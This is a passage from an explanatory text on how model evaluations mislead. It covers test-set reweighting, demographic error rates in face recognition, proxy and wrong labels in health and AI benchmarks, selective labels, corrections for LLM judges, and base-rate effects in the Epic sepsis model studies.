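Here p_use(x) is the share of such cases in use and p_test(x) their share in the test set. With n test cases, and with cᵢ equal to 1 if the model is right on case i and 0 if it is wrong, the estimate is

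accuracy in use ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)cᵢ

This works because p_test(x) × w(x) = p_use(x), so each kind of case contributes as much to the average as it would in use. Suppose the test set in the opening example has 900 easy cases, of which the model gets 855 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 70 right. If half the cases in use are hard, each easy case has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard one 0.5/0.1, or 5. Without a new test, the weighted number of correct answers is 475 + 350 = 825 out of 1,000, a weighted accuracy of 82.5%.

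If the prevalence changes, the developer instead weights each case by its answer y, with a weight of p_use(y)/p_test(y). When the lender's default rate doubles, each default in its test set counts twice and each repayment counts 0.89 times. The weighted accuracy is again 84%.

The method fails when the test set contains no cases of some kind that will occur in use, because p_test(x) is then zero and the formula divides by it. The lender can't reweight its accepted applicants to represent people it has never accepted, unless it has good reason to think the two groups would behave alike.

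Having very few cases of a kind is nearly as bad, because the result then depends heavily on them. A common approximation is that a weighted test set is as informative as (Σw)² / Σw² equally weighted cases. The 1,000 test cases in the example above are therefore about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. If only ten of them had been hard, each hard case would have had a weight of 50, and the test set would have been about as informative as 40 equally weighted cases.

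The weights also have to reflect whatever makes cases easy or hard. A lender that weights by age will misjudge the model's performance if the important difference is between new and returning customers. It also needs to know the mix of cases the model receives in use, which it often has to guess. If the relation between input and answer has changed, the weights change how much each kind of case counts but don't correct the outdated answers in the test set.

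### Face recognition by group

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made separate testing by demographic group widely known. They studied programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, a different task from recognising who the person is. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups.

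Current face recognition algorithms vary greatly in how much their error rates differ between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test in which algorithms search for a face in a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs. A false positive occurs when an algorithm returns a match for someone who is not in the database. For one algorithm, the false-positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. For another, it was about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women. For a third, no group's rate was more than about three times that of East European women.

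NIST warns that these rates do not apply to other databases, because they depend partly on how many people of each group a database contains. The test database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, and a search is more likely to return a false match when there are more similar faces. If the rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of such faces, this difference explains a factor of about 3.4 of the 200-fold gap. The database held only 10,675 West African women, so by the same reasoning the 19-fold gap understates how much worse that algorithm is at telling them apart.

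False positives and missed matches also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which covers comparisons between two photographs, missed matches depend strongly on image quality. For example, poor lighting can make the algorithm miss more dark-skinned people, and a camera at the wrong height can make it miss very tall or short people. False positives differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups. Better cameras would therefore reduce missed matches more than false positives.

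#### The police database

British police use face recognition to compare pictures of unknown suspects with the Police National Database. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, evaluates the Cognitec algorithm that police use for this. The laboratory had photographs of 401 actors, film extras and police cadets. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

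With no threshold for the similarity score, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.91% of the searches for people in the database, with almost no difference between groups. But it then also returns candidates for everyone who is not in the database, which police can limit by setting a threshold. In the table below, the hit rate is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person among the top two candidates.

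| Group | Hit rate, threshold 0.9 | False-positive rate, threshold 0.8 | False-positive rate, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Everyone tested | 91.9% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm produced no false positives in any group but missed 17% of the Black men and 1% of the Asian men. At 0.8, it found almost everyone, but Black women had by far the highest false-positive rate. Group results therefore mean little unless the developer also states the threshold. Each group had only 45 to 86 people, but the difference in false positives between Black women and Black men at 0.8 was too large to attribute to chance.

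The National Physical Laboratory also reweighted its results. At a threshold of 0.7, a search for someone outside the database had a 34% chance of returning a false candidate with equal numbers from all six groups. That chance fell to 15% when the laboratory weighted the groups by the census for England and Wales, and to 13% when it used police arrest figures. Weighting the right-hand column of the table by each group's share of arrests gives about 14%, which roughly matches the last figure. White men made up 69% of those arrests and had the lowest false-positive rate.

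The drop from 34% to 13% did not improve results for anyone. A search with a photograph of a Black woman who was not in the database still returned a false candidate 71.6% of the time. The people at risk from this error are those in the database, because one of them may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph.

These results apply to version 5.5 of the software, which was the right version to test because the police were using it. Later versions may be more accurate and much less biased, as the company says in a quote in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

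The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for a new national service. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), it made no errors on the same photographs at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, because the lowest score for a true match was 3981 and the highest for a false one was 3051. Differences between groups appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, for example, the hit rate was 98.3% for Asian men and 90.2% for Black women.

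A perfect score on this test set does not show how well the algorithm will work on police pictures. The people in the test photographs had cooperated, most images were in focus, and the faces were large. Police often search with stills from security cameras, doorbells and phones. The laboratory notes that similarity scores can change with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold. On blurred pictures, the gap between the scores of true and false matches might disappear. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the settings will be based on this test and other evidence, and that the service will be monitored in use.

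#### Cameras in the street

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Essex Police used a system made by Corsight at a threshold of 55, and two research teams tested it at that setting.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a hit rate of 89%. The laboratory ran the software on videos of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford, and the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Bright weather probably made recognition easier in the laboratory's test, as did watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the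 videos. Police may have only an old photograph of a wanted person. The two hit rates alone can't show which conditions caused the difference.

The tests also led to different conclusions about groups. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system in the Cambridge study was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

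The National Physical Laboratory also found the highest hit rate among Black men, at 94%, and the lowest among white men, at 86%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Filming conditions may explain part of it. The hit rate varied between 84% and 93% across filming days, and more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest rate than on any other. To separate the two effects, the laboratory would need to compare groups filmed on the same day.

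At a threshold of 55, only three volunteers triggered false alerts, too few to compare groups. Differences became statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below. At 40, with a watchlist of 180,000 images, the false-alert rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. The laboratory used such a long watchlist to make differences easier to detect, and it expects about a tenth as many false alerts with 18,000 images.

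Essex Police paused its use of the system after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, and later resumed it. Before these two studies came out, the force had said it would set the threshold at "0.6 or above" to keep false-positive rates fair across groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of software by another company, NEC. Each company has its own scale for similarity scores, so the police cannot use a threshold that is fair across groups in NEC's software to decide where to set Corsight's.

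## What counts as the right answer

The National Physical Laboratory knew who was in each of its photographs, so it knew whether a match was right. Most developers know less about their test cases. They score a model by how often it agrees with the labels, whether or not the labels are correct. If a lender's clerk enters a repaid loan as a default, a model that correctly predicted repayment is marked wrong. A label can also be entered correctly but record something other than what the developer wants to measure.

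### Health cost in place of health need

Many American health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that a large academic hospital used to select patients for a care programme. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict the total cost of their care the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for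 the programme automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Test results showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

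Both findings can be true because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

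To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
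| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model outperforms the others on the label it was trained to predict, so a developer who compared them on total cost would choose the first. The share of Black patients in the group almost doubles from the first model to the last.

The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above that cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result indicates the size of the gap, but none of the retrained models came near 46.5%.

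Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with the same scores, and chance could explain the difference. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

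Comparing the model's scores with diagnoses, separately for each group, exposed the problem. This comparison is a check of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of construct validity would have missed the problem. That is plausible for a check on all patients together, because cost and illness are closely related. Diagnoses are also an imperfect measure of need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, so the true gap could be larger.

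### Wrong labels

When a label does record the right thing, some of the entries will still be wrong. Take a task with two possible answers, a model that is right with probability a, and labels that are wrong with probability e. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the model and the label are both right with probability a(1 − e) and both wrong with probability (1 − a)e. With only two answers, two wrong ones must be the same, so the model scores a point in either case:

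measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a task has two possible answers and 5% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time will have a measured accuracy of about 90.5%, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors. The model and the label are both right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong, and so in agreement, in another 0.25%. A perfect model would score 95%. In general, a model with true accuracy a scores e + a(1 − 2e), where e is the share of labels that are wrong. Label errors therefore shrink the gap between any two models by a tenth in this example but leave the better one ahead. With more than two possible answers, the model and the label can give different wrong answers, so measured accuracy is a little lower.

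A model's mistakes are often correlated with the mistakes in the test labels, because developers train models on labels from the same source. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of scanned litigation documents that developers use to test document classifiers, and finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test documents have the same error rate as the whole collection, a model whose mistakes were unrelated to the label mistakes could score at most 89.5%. One model has scored 98.8%, so it must reproduce most of the wrong labels. Even if it is right about all of the 1.2% of documents where it disagrees with the labels, its true accuracy is at most 89.5% + 1.2% = 90.7%. A model can reproduce a wrong label by recalling a near-duplicate from its training data, and about 35% of the test pages have one.

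Wrong labels can also make good models look worse than they are. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, which developers use to compare language models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the questions and answers, and used language models to solve the questions as a cross-check. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. These figures do not give an error rate for scoring, because some revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which does not affect the score.

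After the revision, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 24.9% to 36.4%. The ranking of the seven models in the published results stayed the same across all text-only questions. On those with a new wording or answer, however, GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52% and from third place to first, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Because the reviewers could see where the models' answers differed from the official one, they were probably more likely to find errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them.

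*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), by another team, confirms that the exam has faulty answers. In a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense. Other questions have more than one defensible answer. In one about material fatigue, the official answer is based on a maximum of 10 million load cycles. One million is an equally standard choice, but a model that uses it gets no credit.

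FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors that mattered for scoring. In May 2026 its developer, the research group Epoch AI, announced on the page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June it released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Together, these make up 42% of the original 350 problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all the models but their ranking stayed similar.

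In other cases the ranking does change. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares the scores of 16 programs that turn questions into database queries, before and after the answers in part of the BIRD benchmark were corrected. Twelve scored higher after the correction, four scored lower, and their order changed considerably. For the average program, 16.4 answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. A company that chose a program from the old ranking could have picked a worse one. Faulty tests in coding benchmarks carry the same risk.

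Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors try to find the suspicious ones first. The method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the rest. Benchmark developers rarely change labels after release, and others copy the labels, errors included, into new benchmarks.

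Corrections can introduce errors too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its corrected answers to school mathematics questions with another team's. The two sets of answers agreed on 99 of the 100 questions that both teams had checked. On the remaining one, an expert on the other team had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Using models to look for errors does not always work. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the models missed almost all the wrong labels that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify.

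### Outcomes nobody observed

The lender may record every repayment correctly, but it has labels only for the people it lent to. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail decisions, where a court can observe whether defendants reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them.

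Suppose the 1,000 loans in the lender's test came from 1,500 applicants, and the lender refused the other 500. The model was right about 870 of the 1,000, or 87%. If loan officers refused only hopeless cases that the model would also have flagged, it might be right about 475 of the 500. Its accuracy on all applicants would be (870 + 475)/1,500 = 89.7%, so the test score is too low. If the officers refused mainly doubtful cases, and the model is right about only 325 of the 500, its accuracy would be 79.7% and the test score is too high.

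The score can also be too high because the officers have information that the model wasn't given. Suppose 100 applicants look equally safe on paper, and the model flags none of them. After interviewing them, the officers refuse 20, of whom 15 would have defaulted. Of the 80 they accept, four default. The model is right about 76 of the 80 people in the lender's records, or 95%, but it would have been right about only 81% of all 100 applicants. The officers' screening raised the model's measured accuracy, and the lender would lose that gain if it replaced them with the model.

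*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that, without further assumptions, data on accepted loans cannot determine the average error for all applicants. Reject inference, an approach used in credit scoring, predicts the missing outcomes from those of accepted applicants with the same details. In the interview example, it would predict that 95% of the 20 refused applicants would have repaid, when only five (25%) would have.

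The lender can calculate bounds instead. If a share r of applicants have labels and the model is right about a share a of those, its accuracy on all applicants is at least ra and at most ra + (1 − r). The lower bound applies if the model is wrong about every unlabelled applicant, and the upper bound if it is right about every one. Here r is two thirds and a is 87%, so the bounds are 58% and 91.3%.

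This range narrows under the plausible assumption that refused applicants default at least as often as accepted applicants for whom the model made the same prediction. Suppose the model flags 300 of the 500 refused applicants. Of the accepted applicants it flagged, 40% defaulted, so it is right about at least 120 of the 300, which raises the lower bound to 990/1,500 = 66%. Of the accepted applicants it did not flag, 95.3% repaid, so it is right about at most 191 of the other 200, and the upper bound drops only to 90.7%. The range is still wide, but it is more informative than the 87% figure alone.

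Random approvals give a much better estimate. The lender could pick 50 of the 500 at random, lend to them anyway and see who repays. If the model was right about 35 of the 50, it is probably right for roughly 70% of the refused applicants, and its estimated overall accuracy is (870 + 350)/1,500 = 81.3%. With only 50 random approvals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 86%. A lender may accept losing money on the extra defaults, but a judge cannot release dangerous defendants at random to improve a test.

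When random approvals are not possible, researchers can use disagreement between decision-makers. If loan applications are assigned to officers at random, a lenient officer will approve some people whom a strict colleague would have refused, and their repayments are on record. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses the cases this method does not cover, in which the experts all make the same decision. If every officer would refuse an applicant, for example, there is no outcome to compare with the model's prediction.

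Doctors' treatment decisions can determine whether anyone observes a patient's recovery. For a model that predicts recovery in neurology, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes two separate evaluations. One uses the usual measures on patients whose outcome is known. The other compares the model's predictions for the remaining patients with experts' opinions of what would have happened. Those opinions may be wrong, but reporting the two results separately keeps readers from mistaking the opinions for observations. Acting on a prediction can also change an outcome that is observed, which is a different problem.

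### Another model as the judge

A summary or a piece of advice can't be checked against a single right answer. Developers therefore often use a second language model, called the judge, to mark each answer as good or bad, and report the share marked good.

Suppose a share θ of the answers are good, and the judge passes a share t of the good answers and a share f of the bad ones. The observed pass rate is then

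p = θt + (1 − θ)f

If the judge is wrong equally often about good and bad answers, so that t = 1 − e and f = e, this is the formula for wrong labels again. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by t − f gives the true rate:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

With an observed pass rate of 62%, a true-pass rate t of 90% and a false-pass rate f of 20%, the corrected rate is (62 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 60%. The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. The same judge would give a pass rate of 41% to a model with only 30% good answers, and 83% to one with 90%. Because it scores weak models too high and strong ones too low, progress looks slower than it is.

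Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. To estimate t and f, people mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. The answers that people passed provide t, and the answers they failed provide f, so the sample has to contain enough of both. If 95% of a model's answers are good, a random sample of 200 will contain only about ten bad ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

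[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

where n is the number of answers in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the human-marked sample. In the example above, 1,000 test answers and a sample of 100 good and 100 bad ones give a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. More test answers help only up to a point. Even an unlimited number would leave a margin of nearly seven points either way, and reducing that to five points would take about 365 human-marked answers.

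Lee and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 human-marked ones. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

A developer with 200 human verdicts could also ignore the judge and report the share of answers that people passed. If the 200 are a random sample of the test, the margin in this example is again just under seven points, so the judge adds nothing. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally reliable on good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to be able to beat using the same number of human verdicts directly. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. GPT-4.1-mini was good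 enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for judges.

The correction is riskier when a developer compares two models but measures the judge's mistakes on only one of them. Suppose 60% of model A's answers are good, and the judge passes 90% of its good answers and 20% of its bad ones. Only 50% of model B's answers are good. The judge also passes 90% of B's good answers, but it passes 40% of the bad ones because they are more persuasive, so it passes 65% of B's answers overall. Corrected with A's rates, B's score is (65 − 20)/70 = 64%, which puts it four points ahead of A when it is actually ten points behind.

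Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in real data. Gemma 4 31B judged the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions. In mathematics, t − f was similar for both models, at 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5's. Since the correction divides by t − f, a small value magnifies every error in the estimates. In one of the two subjects, a comparison that applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

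Fiedler therefore recommends measuring t − f separately for each model and reporting it with a confidence interval. If the values clearly differ, the developer should not use one model's error rates to correct another's score. If t − f is low for either model, all the estimates are less reliable.

Another method, PPI++, was more stable with weak judges in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the pass rate people gave in their sample and adjusts it according to how the judge's pass rate differs between the sample and the full test. It generally needs human verdicts on every model's answers, which removes much of the saving. Lee and colleagues also show that the basic version of this method is biased if the sample and the test contain different shares of good answers. The older correction avoids this bias if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

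## Choosing the metric, the threshold and the unit of counting

Even when every label is right, a developer has to choose which errors to count and how to weigh them. In the stadium gate example, suppose 50,000 people come to a match, five of whom are wanted, and the system flags 90% of wanted people and 0.1% of everyone else. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five wanted people and about 50 innocent visitors.

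The system is wrong about roughly 50 people out of 50,000, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A gate that flagged nobody would be more accurate, at 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the five wanted people. A guard responding to an alert instead needs the PPV, the share of flagged people who are wanted, which is 4.5/54.5, or about 8%.

### Base rates

The PPV follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Write π for the prevalence. In a crowd of N people, πN are wanted, and the system flags sensitivity × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are innocent, and it flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)N of those. The PPV is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

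PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio of true alerts to false ones:

true alerts per false alert = π/(1 − π) × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

Here π/(1 − π) is the number of wanted people per innocent visitor, or 1 to 9,999. The likelihood ratio, sensitivity/(1 − specificity), is how many times more likely the system is to flag a wanted person than an innocent one. At the gate it is 0.9/0.001 = 900. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 true alerts per false one. For half the alerts to be true, the likelihood ratio would have to be 9,999, which at the same sensitivity means a false-alarm rate of 0.009%.

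If 500 of the 50,000 visitors were wanted, the same system would have a PPV of 90%. A vendor that tested it on equal numbers of wanted and innocent people could truthfully report a PPV of 99.9%. A PPV therefore means little without the prevalence in the test set.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of sepsis and updates the score several times an hour. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

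*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model gave alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the stays with alerts, fewer than 3%, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

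Later tests elsewhere gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of this version and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), with the whole interval below Epic's range. The individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any one hospital. Two of the three studies also came from the University of Michigan and covered overlapping periods.

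Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic and his team defined sepsis differently. Epic had not miscalculated, but it took its cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies. A study by Cull and colleagues that also identified cases by diagnosis codes got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range, which fits Singh's explanation.

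The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, which added to the problem. An order for antibiotics reveals what a doctor already suspects, so using it as an input is the same kind of leakage as using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. If the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis an hour after the order, a test that counts all scores up to that point credits the model with a correct prediction.

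*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. It took each patient's highest score up to each of three cutoff times. The last cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

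| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until then or the first such order, whichever came earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the stays with sepsis, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the definition. Before the orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues acknowledge that part of the drop could come from less data being available early in a stay.

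The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a news article about the study, describes the result as an "accuracy" no better than a coin toss, but the figure is an AUROC. Because sepsis occurred in about 5% of stays, a model that never gave an alert would have had an accuracy of about 95%.

The time window for counting a prediction as correct matters as much as the cutoff. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model gave an alert in 7,183 of them, and in 2,253 of those the patient had sepsis at some point during the hospital stay, a PPV of 31%. Only 550 patients developed sepsis within six hours of the alert, the window Epic recommends, which gives a PPV below 8%. The shorter window turns the other 1,703 true alerts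 into false ones, although the model and its alerts are the same. The 31% also overstates how well the model predicts sepsis, because half of the 2,253 alerts came after sepsis had begun.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. In a statement quoted in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review), the company said that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped it choose this definition.

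Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own data (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). To compare the systems, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
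|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which sensitivity is 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score, one result per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV when sepsis must follow within four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

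MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, and the model had kept its MetroHealth sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 96%, about half of the patients it flagged would have had sepsis. An administrator who compared the two systems by PPV alone would pick Oregon, where the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

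The four-hour figures come from counting every score separately, at the same thresholds. An alert is correct only if sepsis follows within four hours. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 such alerts to find a correct one.

The first-hour rule also makes the results look better than they are. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The model had no usable score for these patients before their sepsis began. If they count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan, 51% in Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. Hospitals that draw blood faster have fewer cases excluded, so part of the difference between hospitals comes from the speed of their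 blood testing.

On the same visits, the old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version outperformed it at every site and threshold. The new version also depends less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell by no more than about 0.03 at any site. Doctors could see the alerts during the study, so the alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define a case.

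Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. Across 198,494 visits, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It stayed the same when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, and they conclude that the model held up before doctors recognised sepsis. But the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which suggests that the model's performance still depends partly on doctors' suspicions.

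### One result per patient or one per prediction

The new model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets almost 700 of them. A tester can reduce these to one result per patient or judge each prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Of these stays, 1,049 involved sepsis. They tested the general version of the model, without local training, and hid its scores from staff. They counted scores of 25 or more as alerts.

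The count per patient used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

For the count per prediction, they went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. Each hour they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated the AUROC separately for each hour since admission and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62. The PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

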